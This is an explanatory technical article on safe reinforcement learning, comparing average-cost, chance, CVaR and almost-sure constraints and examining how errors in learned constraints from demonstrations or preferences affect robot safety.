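# Worst-case and average-cost safety limits in reinforcement learning with learned constraints

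## Constraints that an agent has to learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures how unsafe a step or an episode was, and a limit on that cost. Most methods limit the average cost, so individual episodes may exceed the limit as long as the mean does not. Often nobody has specified the cost function, and the agent has to infer it from examples of safe behaviour or from human judgements. The inferred constraint is called a learned constraint. The agent's safety depends both on the kind of limit the method enforces and on how closely the learned constraint matches the real one.

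### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

Safety-Gymnasium is a suite of simulated environments that researchers use to compare safe reinforcement-learning methods. In its navigation task *Goal*, a robot drives towards a goal across a small square floor with eight randomly placed hazard areas. The state is the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and hazards at one moment. An action is what the robot does at one step. For Point, the simplest robot in the suite, it consists of two numbers between −1 and 1.

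At each step the robot receives a reward of (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last is its previous distance from the goal, D_now is its current distance and β is a scaling factor. The reward is therefore positive when the robot moves closer and negative when it moves away. The robot also earns a bonus when it reaches the goal, and the simulator then moves the goal somewhere else. An episode is one run of the task, here 1,000 steps.

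An agent chooses its actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy to increase total reward. Many algorithms do this using a value function, which estimates future reward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the suite, sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

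Suppose a hazard lies on the straight line between the robot and the goal. The reward depends only on distance, so driving through the hazard has a higher Q-value than going round it, and an agent that maximises reward will drive through it.

### Adding a cost limit

The standard model for ruling this out is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which one state leads to another. The constrained version adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d, and the agent has to solve

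$$\max_\pi \ J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

E_π is the average over the random starting states, actions and environment responses that occur when the agent follows π. The inequality on the right is the expected-cost constraint. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. Their test suite, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), is the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of limit "soft", since some episodes may cost more than d as long as others cost less. Stricter limits, which apply to individual episodes or steps, need a different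 inequality.

### Putting a price on cost

Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise one quantity, and a CMDP has two. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price per unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J^R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The agent runs some episodes and improves its policy on the priced reward r − λc. The algorithm then compares the mean cost of those episodes with the limit and moves the price, in the simplest version by

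$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J^C-d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Take a limit of 25, a mean cost of 45 and a step size of 0.035. The price goes up by 0.035 × 20 = 0.7, and an action that costs one unit must now bring in 0.7 more reward to be worth taking. When the mean falls below 25 the price sinks again and the policy drifts back towards riskier routes. If all goes well the process settles with the mean cost at the limit, or with a price of zero where the limit makes no difference. The update uses only the mean, so the way in which cost is spread over the episodes has no effect on the price.

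In theory, the Lagrangian form of the problem has no duality gap, so its optimum equals that of the original problem, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. But Ji and colleagues found that, in practice, methods with Lagrange multipliers are sensitive to their settings. A high learning rate for λ makes the cost swing around the limit, and a low one slows training. In their experiments, a PID controller, which also accounts for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing, reduced the swings.

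### What one unit of cost means

Safety-Gymnasium offers several robots and tasks. A robot may have to drive to a goal, push a box, press buttons, run or move in a circle, and it may meet hazards, pillars, fragile vases or moving objects. The version of the Goal task with eight hazards also has a vase, but only the hazards carry a cost. The next level has ten hazards and ten vases, and both carry a cost.

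The unit of cost is easiest to understand in the suite's robot-hand tasks, where each step has a cost of 1 if a finger joint leaves its safe range and 0 otherwise. In the Goal task, the robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard. If each step inside a hazard also counts as 1, the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used throughout allows 25 such steps in a 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of the time. In the velocity tasks, the cost depends on the robot's speed, so a cost of 25 does not represent the same degree of danger in every task.

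Ji and colleagues report the following means for the Point robot in the eight-hazard Goal task, from ten evaluation iterations and several training runs. PPO and TRPO are common algorithms for training policies.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 26.32 | 48.20 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 8.15 | 26.31 |
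| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 18.99 | 22.87 |

Of these four, only TRPO with a multiplier kept its mean cost under the limit. PPO with a plain multiplier lost more than half of the reward and still exceeded the limit by 50%. The simulator gave all of these agents the true cost at every step, so learned constraints did not cause these failures.

### When nobody has written the cost down

Outside a simulator there may be no such signal. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of merging on a motorway. A small gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but fast traffic in bad weather calls for a larger one, and drivers judge this without a formula. Other requirements are partly a matter of taste. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of manoeuvres that passengers find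 uncomfortable, which are hard for designers to quantify in advance. Researchers therefore infer the cost from data, and three kinds of data are common.

Safe demonstrations are recordings of an expert doing the task while satisfying the constraint. The learner sees states, actions and rewards but no costs. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraint from these recordings, given the known reward.

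Pairwise preferences ask less of people: someone looks at two episodes and picks the safer one. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If Ĉ(τ) is the learned cost of episode τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two episodes have learned costs of 3 and 5, the model predicts that people choose the lower-cost episode about 88% of the time. Training adjusts Ĉ until such predictions fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to the cost of every episode leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the cost at which an episode becomes unsafe.

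Safe/unsafe labels supply that point. Li and colleagues set the learned limit at zero and treat each label as a comparison between the episode and an imaginary one exactly at the limit. The probability that an episode is safe is then σ(−Ĉ(τ)), which is above one half when the learned cost Ĉ(τ) is negative. They collect labels and preferences together and train one cost function on both.

### The ICRL loop

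An agent learning from demonstrations guesses the constraints and then corrects its guesses. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a grid world, a board of cells on which the agent looks for the shortest path to a goal, while the expert takes a detour.

1. Guess a constraint. At the outset the learner has no reason to forbid anything, so every cell is open.
2. Train a policy under the guess. This is the constrained problem from above with the guessed cost in place of the real one, and the usual tool is again a Lagrange multiplier. In the first round the policy takes the direct path.
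3. Compare the policy with the demonstrations. The direct path crosses cells that the expert never entered. The reward is known and the direct path earns more of it, so an expert who was free to take it would have done so.
4. Revise the constraint. The learner marks the suspicious cells as forbidden and goes back to step 2. The new policy may find another shortcut, which leads to another revision, and the loop ends when the policy reproduces the expert's path.

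Continuous states and actions can't be listed as cells, so a neural network φ(s, a) estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely action a is to be safe in state s. The revision step raises φ on the state-action pairs in the demonstrations and lowers it on the pairs that the current policy visits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same two-part structure. An outer step fits a classifier that separates the expert's states from the policy's, and an inner step trains a policy under that classifier.

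A common definition of an episode's cost is one minus the product of φ over all its steps. This definition is severe: if each of 1,000 steps has a φ of 0.999, the product is 0.37 and the cost is 0.63. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that a single step outside the demonstrations can give the whole episode a high cost, which may make the agent very conservative.

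Demonstrations are also consistent with many different constraints. A rule that forbids everything the expert did not do would fit the recordings perfectly but be useless anywhere else. ICRL methods therefore look for a small constraint that forbids only what is needed to explain the expert's detours, and any error in the constraint they infer is a further source of risk.

Learning a penalty in the reward instead of a constraint may fail when conditions change, as a small example in the survey shows. The short route to a goal earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the short route explains this choice, since it lowers that route's reward to 8.5. In a place where the detour earns only 8, the penalised agent takes the short route, while an agent that has learned that the short route is forbidden still takes the detour.

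### From 2020 to 2026

The survey's overview of ICRL starts with Scobee and Sastry's (2020) method, though it also lists a Bayesian method that Park and colleagues published in 2019. Scobee and Sastry's method works on discrete states and greedily adds one state at a time to the forbidden set to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the set with the neural network φ, which extended ICRL to continuous states and actions. Later methods handle stochastic environments, small sets of demonstrations and multiple agents.

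*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes basic difficulties that ICRL still had in October 2026. ICRL usually needs a lot of trial and error in the environment, the agent may break the real constraint while learning it, and few methods guarantee that the recovered constraint is accurate. Offline methods avoid the trial and error by learning from a fixed data set. However, ICSDICE, the main offline method, needs recordings of policies that may have violated the constraint, and in a real system someone has to produce those recordings.

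Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by fitting a model of the robot's dynamics to the safe demonstrations, then searching that model for behaviour close to the expert's that would have earned more reward. The method treats such behaviour as probably forbidden, without anyone having to carry it out. In simulated control tasks, it produced better constraints and safer policies than existing offline methods. The inference assumes that the expert found the best permitted behaviour among similar options. If the expert overlooked a better one, the method can mistake a harmless shortcut for a dangerous one.

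Other methods try to use fewer demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points where a new demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros estimate only whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, without recovering the constraint.

### Seeds, and what an average averages over

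Training involves a lot of chance. The computer generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, which determines the network's initial weights, the random layouts and the actions that the agent tries out. The same program with another seed produces a different policy, often with a different mean cost. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated each experiment in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with several seeds and reported a mean and a standard deviation.

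A published mean cost can average over several things, often more than one at once. It may average over episodes, since the same policy can have a low-cost episode and then a high-cost one from the same starting state. It may average over starting states, so that in the Goal task a layout with hazards crowded around the goal goes into the same mean as one with a clear path. A method may also average over possible constraints. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a method, VICRL, that learns a probability distribution for φ instead of a single estimate. An average φ of 0.5 can then mean that all the candidate constraints rate an action as borderline, or that half allow it and half forbid it outright.

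The last possibility is an average over training runs. The mean cost of 22.87 for TRPO in the table above combines policies from several seeds. A deployed robot runs only one of those policies, and that policy's mean cost may be above 25.

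## What an average cost limit allows, and what stricter limits rule out

A policy whose mean cost is exactly at the limit can still have episodes far above it. Suppose a robot in the Goal task finishes 90% of its episodes without touching a hazard and spends 250 steps inside hazards in each of the other 10%. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, which meets a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost ten times the limit.

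### How much an average can hide

Write C for the total cost of one episode and assume that no step has a negative cost. Markov's inequality bounds the share of episodes that can reach any level a > 0. To derive it, replace each episode's cost by a if it is at least a, and by 0 otherwise. No episode's number goes up, so the mean of the new numbers, a × P(C ≥ a), is at most the mean of C. Dividing by a gives

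$$P(C\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

For a mean of 25 and a = 250, the bound is 10%, so no policy with that mean can have more than 10% of its episodes cost 250 or more. The robot above reaches this bound because its episodes cost either 0 or exactly 250, so the replacement changes nothing. The same mean permits half of all episodes to cost 50, or 2.5% of them to cost 1,000, which is the cost of spending a whole episode inside hazards. The inequality rules out very little just above the limit. If costs are whole numbers, 25 out of every 26 episodes may cost 26.

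Trained agents can come close to this extreme. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran 100 evaluation episodes for each trained policy and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. In a task where the robot pushes a box, one method had a mean cost of 20, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so practically all of the mean came from those episodes and the other 90% had almost no cost. The agent also earned no reward. In the eight-hazard Goal task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for expected-cost limits, had a mean cost of 19, with the worst tenth averaging 139 and the rest about 6. Both results are averages over three training runs.

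C is the sum of step costs, without the discount factor in the CMDP formula. Discounting makes a limit even looser. With γ = 0.99, a step inside a hazard at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) leaves the discount out of its probability limits because in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one. Tetteh and Fleming tested implementations that discount cost during training, but the reported totals are undiscounted.

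### Limits on the rest of the distribution

A chance constraint limits the violation probability:

$$P(C>d)\le\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 5%, at most one episode in twenty may cost more than d. An equivalent form uses the Value-at-Risk (VaR), which *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a minimum:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(C)=\min\{z: P(C\le z)\ge 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

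For ε = 5%, the (1 − ε)-quantile of the episode cost C is the lowest level that at least 95% of episodes stay at or below. It is at most d exactly when P(C ≤ d) is at least 95%, which is the same as the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ 5%. Some papers use P(C ≥ d) instead of P(C > d), which makes a difference only if an episode can cost exactly d.

Neither form takes account of how expensive the worst 5% are. The Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) does, by averaging over them, and the corresponding constraint is

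$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du\ \le\ d.$$

The integral covers the worst share ε of episodes. If many episodes have the same cost and they don't all fit into that share, the integral includes only as many as fit. Tetteh and Fleming's average of the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 estimates CVaR with ε = 10%.

The strictest limit on the episode total is the almost-sure constraint:

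$$P(C\le d)=1.$$

*SteinGate* (2026) proposes a training method aimed at rare, very costly episodes. It limits the mean of h(C), where h is a smooth function that designers can choose. If h(C) = C, this is the ordinary expected-cost constraint. If h rises steeply from 0 to 1 near d, the mean of h(C) approximates the violation probability.

Papers do not always use these names in the same way. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses "CVaR" for a limit on the mean excess, which is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds d, counting episodes below d as zero. For the robot with the 250-step episodes, the mean excess over 25 is 0.1 × 225 = 22.5, but the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is 250, so a sensible threshold for one measure would not suit the other.

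"High probability" can also refer to the randomness of training rather than of episodes. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the method runs meets its expected-cost limit. However small δ is, this guarantee still allows a policy that incurs a cost of 250 in every tenth episode.

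### Which limits imply which

If no episode costs more than d, the average of any group of episodes is also at most d, so the almost-sure constraint implies the other three. A CVaR limit implies both the mean limit and the chance constraint with the same d and ε. The average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes, so the overall mean must also be at most d. The VaR is the lowest cost in the worst share of episodes, so it cannot be higher than the average over that share. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) accordingly calls a CVaR limit a safe approximation of the chance constraint.

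None of these implications can be reversed. The policies below are invented, and the limits use d = 25 and ε = 5%.

| Episode cost | Mean | P(C > 25) | VaR (95%) | CVaR (worst 5%) | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 90%, 250 in 10% | 25 | 10% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0 in 95%, 1,000 in 5% | 50 | 5% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 in 99%, 100 in 1% | 1 | 1% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

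The policy in the first row meets the mean limit but breaks the chance constraint. The policy in the second row does the reverse. Exactly 5% of its episodes exceed the limit, which the chance constraint permits, but their costs are so high that the mean is twice the limit. A chance constraint is therefore not simply a stricter version of a mean limit. The third policy meets the CVaR limit, because a fifth of its worst 5% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, which averages to 20, but it breaks the almost-sure constraint.

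A low enough mean limit can imply the others. By Markov's inequality, if the mean is at most εd, the share of episodes that cost d or more is at most ε. The CVaR is then also at most d, because the average over the worst share ε of episodes is at most 1/ε times the overall mean. For d = 25 and ε = 5%, the mean would have to be at most 1.25, which rules out the policy that always costs 25, even though that policy never breaks the real limit.

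### A limit of zero

Most of the differences disappear when d is zero. If a non-negative cost has a mean of zero, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ a) = 0 for every positive a, so an episode has a positive cost with probability zero. Non-negative step costs that add up to zero must also each be zero. The mean, CVaR and almost-sure constraints therefore accept the same policies as a limit of zero on every step. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that avoiding dangerous states altogether is a special case of both an average and an almost-sure limit, with costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 0. The chance constraint remains looser because it still lets a share ε of episodes have some cost.

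The argument holds only if costs cannot be negative, but learned costs often can be. On the scale that Li and colleagues use, a mean cost of zero may come from a safe episode at −10 and an unsafe one at +10.

The mean must also be exactly zero, which training rarely achieves. If one episode in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.1, and an evaluation of 100 episodes would miss the failure 99% of the time.

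### Six tiles of snow or ice

In the example so far, the bad episodes raise the mean, but an option with rare high costs can also have the lower mean. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a 4 × 4 grid world in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. Getting from one corner to the opposite one takes at least six moves. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, with a 10% chance of a slip that adds 10, so it costs 1.5 on average.

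Simplify this to a choice between six snow tiles and six ice tiles that earn the same reward. Snow always costs 12. Ice costs 3 plus 10 for every slip, and the number of slips follows a binomial distribution:

| Slips on six ice tiles | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 13 | 35.4% |
| 2 | 23 | 9.8% |
| 3 or more | 33 to 63 | 1.6% |

The mean cost on ice is 3 + 6 × 0.1 × 10 = 9. One slip brings an episode's cost to 13, which is within a limit of 15, but two slips bring it to 23. The probabilities of no slips and exactly one slip are 0.531 and 0.354, so 11.4% of episodes on ice exceed the limit (1 − 0.531 − 0.354, up to rounding).

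| Limit | Snow | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total at most 15 | 12, meets it | 9, meets it |
| 95th percentile at most 15 | 12, meets it | 23, fails |
| Mean of worst 5% at most 15 | 12, meets it | 26.4, fails |
| Every total at most 15 | 12, meets it | up to 63, fails |
| Every tile at most 2 | 2, meets it | up to 10.5, fails |

The mean limit allows both routes, and any positive penalty on mean cost then makes the icy route the better choice. In Tangri and Calliess's experiment, CPO with a limit on mean cost did settle on the icy route. The other four limits allow only the snowy route.

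Lowering the mean limit cannot rule out the ice route without also ruling out the snow route. Both routes meet a limit between 12 and 15, only the ice route meets one between 9 and 12, and neither meets one below 9. A designer who responds to accidents on the ice by lowering the mean limit will therefore rule out the safe route first.

An all-ice route fails the chance constraint when ε is 5% or 10%, but passes when ε is 12%. If the agent can mix the two surfaces, the violation probability may also move in the opposite direction from the mean. A route with four ice tiles and two snow tiles has a mean of 10, but a single slip brings the total to 16, so 34% of episodes exceed the limit. With five ice tiles and one snow tile, a single slip brings the total to 14.5, and only 8.1% of episodes exceed the limit. That is the lowest violation probability of any route that includes ice, so at ε = 5%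 the agent has to use only snow.

### Limits on every step

All the limits on totals ignore when the cost occurs. A state-wise constraint applies at each step:

$$P\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every step } t.$$

Without further conditions, a limit ξ on the cost of each step neither implies a given limit on the total cost nor follows from one. If each step costs 0 or 1, every policy meets a step limit of 1, even one that costs 1,000 per episode. An episode whose only cost is a single step of 25 meets a total limit of 25 but breaks any step limit below 25. A step limit caps the total at the number of steps times ξ. Guaranteeing a total of at most 25 over 1,000 steps this way would require a ξ of at most 0.025, which forbids every unsafe step when costs are 0 or 1.

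*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common kinds of limit, including one on the average cost at each step: E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t. This limit offers far less protection than the almost-sure version. If the robot that spends 250 of 1,000 steps inside hazards in every tenth episode does so at random times, its mean cost at each step is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. It then meets a limit of 0.025 at every step, although it still spends a quarter of every tenth episode inside hazards. In the tile example, a mean limit of 1.5 per tile would accept ice and reject snow.

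The survey connects limits on totals with limits on steps through the remaining budget. Let

$$\eta_t = d-\sum_{k<t} c(s_k,a_k)$$

be what is left of the cost limit before step t (the survey's version also includes a discount factor). Because costs are not negative, the total stays within d if and only if each step costs no more than what is left, c(s_t, a_t) ≤ η_t. With a limit of 25 and 20 units already spent, the next step may cost at most 5.

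Wachi and colleagues call one problem transformable into another if a constraint of the second kind can accept exactly the same policies. They use the remaining budget to conclude that almost-sure limits on total cost are transformable into almost-sure limits on the cost of each step, with thresholds that vary over time. They conclude the same for limits on average total cost and average step cost.

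These results hold only if the thresholds may depend on what the agent does. In a two-step episode with a total cost limit of 1, a policy that incurs costs of 1 and then 0 is within the limit, and so is one that incurs 0 and then 1. Thresholds fixed in advance would have to be at least 1 at both steps to allow both policies, but they would then also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at each step, which exceeds the limit. For almost-sure limits, the threshold depends on the costs already incurred in the episode, and for limits on averages, it depends on the policy's expected earlier costs. The transformation is therefore useful for an agent that tracks these costs.

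A small example shows how much keeping track of the accumulated cost can matter. The cost limit is 25 and the episode has two steps. The first step incurs a cost of 0 or 25 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can either incur a cost of 25 to get a reward of 10 or do nothing at no cost.

| Policy | Mean reward | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
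| Never pay | 0 | 12.5 | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 25 | 25% |
| Pay only if the first step was free | 5 | 25 | 0% |

The last two policies have the same mean reward and the same mean cost, but the coin-tossing agent incurs a cost of 50 in a quarter of its episodes, while the agent that remembers its past costs never exceeds 25. Without this memory, an agent can satisfy the almost-sure limit only by never incurring any cost. McMahan and Zhu proved that the loss from forgetting past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They address this by adding the running cost to the state and removing every action that might push the total over the limit.

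McMahan and Zhu's own constraint requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment. For non-negative costs, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the final total, since the running total never falls. The two limits differ when costs can be negative, as with a car that refuels. A limit on the final total would allow a trip in which the car runs out of fuel on the way but ends with a full tank, while a limit on the running total would not.

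*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a threshold for the next action while the agent is running, based on the remaining budget and time.

### From counting unsafe steps to the chance of having any

Sometimes one unsafe state is already a failure. The joint chance constraint then limits the probability that an episode contains any:

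$$P(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some } t)\le\varepsilon.$$

A limit ε on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe steps is difficult to optimise under directly, so a common substitute limits the expected number of unsafe steps to ε. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. If a robot averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, at most 5% of its episodes contain any. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, since every policy that meets it also meets the original limit.

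Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of failure can be much too strict when unsafe steps come in long runs. A robot that enters a hazard in 1% of its episodes and stays for 100 steps has a failure probability of 1%. Its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds according to which limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting the cumulative cost.

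Discounting also weakens the substitute. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, over time steps 0 to T. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so a mean total of at most zero guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. With discounting, the guarantee is only approximate, though the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. The paper also gives a smaller constant to replace δ/(T + 1), which restores the exact guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the replacement is about 2,300 times smaller.

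### Many short entries or one long stay

In the Goal task, an episode can reach a cost of 25 if the robot clips the edge of a hazard 25 times, for one step each time, or if it enters a hazard once and stays for 25 steps. The mean, VaR, CVaR and almost-sure constraints don't distinguish between these episodes, because they depend only on the total cost. A limit on the cost of each step doesn't either, since every unsafe step costs 1 in both. The long stay may be much worse, though, for a robot that overheats or a person standing in its way.

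Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a metric for this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide its length by the length of the episode. Take the highest result in each batch of episodes collected during training, then average over batches:

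$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\Big],$$

where D is a batch, d_τ^max is the longest run in episode τ and l_τ is the episode's length. For the two Goal episodes the ratios are 0.001 and 0.025. Eckel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two paths of similar total cost whose longest runs are 8 steps and 3 steps. They compute the metric separately for each third of training and average only the highest values, so that the worst stretches dominate.

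In their test environment, an agent has to get close to the centre of a circle that is mostly off limits, in episodes of up to 50 steps. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits CVaR, both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over the whole of training. In the last third, though, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. If anything, the comparison was unfavourable to CPO, because it collected ten episodes per batch to WCSAC's one and so had more chances of a high maximum.

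This concerns behaviour during training. In the evaluation afterwards, WCSAC's mean cost was 0.01, while CPO's was 8.28 against a limit of 5. An unsafe algorithm can also have a low EMCC. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.19 in the last third because it took the shortest path through the forbidden region, and it ended with a mean cost of 9. The metric also counts steps regardless of their cost, so a single step with a cost of 100 scores no higher than one with a cost of 1. EMCC is best read together with the total cost.

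### What strictness costs

Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure limits usually reduce reward. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six states and a cost limit of 4. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The agent must always take the third route under an almost-sure limit, but can mix the three under a mean limit. Jiang and colleagues require each route to have a probability of at least 10%, and the agent takes each higher-cost route 10% of the time, for a mean reward of 4. The mean cost is 3.4 according to the step costs they print, though they state 3.8, and a fifth of the episodes exceed the limit. Without the minimum probabilities, the agent could take a higher-cost route half the time, for a mean reward of 5.5 and a mean cost of exactly 4.

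In the same example, the agent always earns 8 under an almost-sure limit of 5, but only 3 if the limit is 4.99. A mean limit of 4.99 would still let it earn almost 8. McMahan and Zhu proved that such jumps are a general feature of their constraint, under which the best achievable reward is not a continuous function of the costs or the budget. A slight error in either can therefore change the best policy completely.

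Finding that policy is also harder. McMahan and Zhu showed that their problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Reward corresponds to value and cost to weight, so the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard in general. If the agent may exceed its budget by a small margin, efficient algorithms exist for many cases. Setting a smaller budget and using an ordinary method for average or chance constraints does not work in general, because it can produce an arbitrarily poor policy or none at all.

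A strict limit may also leave no useful policy. If every route across the lake were ice, an agent could guarantee a total cost below 63 only by not crossing. A chance constraint that allows the total cost to exceed 15 with probability at most ε = 12% would still allow crossing.

In published experiments, the amount of reward lost under stricter limits varies a great deal between tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on the eight-hazard Goal task. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a limit of 25. None of these methods found a policy that was both useful and safe in its worst episodes, though one may exist.

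In a running task with a speed limit, a method with a penalty on CVaR earned slightly less reward than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (an average of 2,868 against 3,146), but it incurred no cost, while PPO's mean cost was 548. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the loss of reward depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. Such episodes were frequent in the running tasks and rare or absent in navigation, but only eight tasks support this explanation, and other differences between running and navigation could account for the result.

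## How uncertainty about the learned constraint affects safety

Every limit in the previous section applies to the agent's cost function. If that function is wrong, the agent can meet its limit and still be unsafe. Li and colleagues measured this in Safety-Gymnasium's Button task, in which a robot has to press the right button without touching obstacles. They trained one agent on a cost inferred from comparisons between episodes, with a learned limit of 0. Its mean learned cost was −0.51, which met that limit, but its mean true cost was 50.78, above the real limit of 40.

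### When a limit on the learned cost carries over

A stricter kind of limit does not solve this problem. Take a learned cost Ĉ that is zero for every episode. Every policy then satisfies P(Ĉ ≤ 0) = 1, even one that spends all 1,000 steps inside hazards. To conclude anything about the true cost C, one needs an inequality between the two, such as

$$C(\tau)\ \le\ \hat C(\tau)+e\quad\text{for every episode } \tau \text{ that the policy can produce},$$

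where e is the most by which the learned cost falls short. If the learned total never exceeds d − e, the true total never exceeds d. The same margin works for limits on the mean, the violation probability, the VaR and the CVaR. If the inequality holds only for the averages of C and Ĉ, it supports a limit on the mean but none of the stricter ones.

An error in a learned constraint threatens safety only if it makes the constraint too loose. In BlockedAnt, a simulated four-legged robot must keep its x-coordinate at −3 or above. Zhang and colleagues gave two methods the form of this rule and had them infer the number. Their own method inferred −2.05, and the offline method ICSDICE inferred −3.99. Both estimates are off by about one unit, but a robot that stays above −2.05 also obeys the real rule, while one that only stays above −3.99 may walk almost a full unit into the forbidden area.

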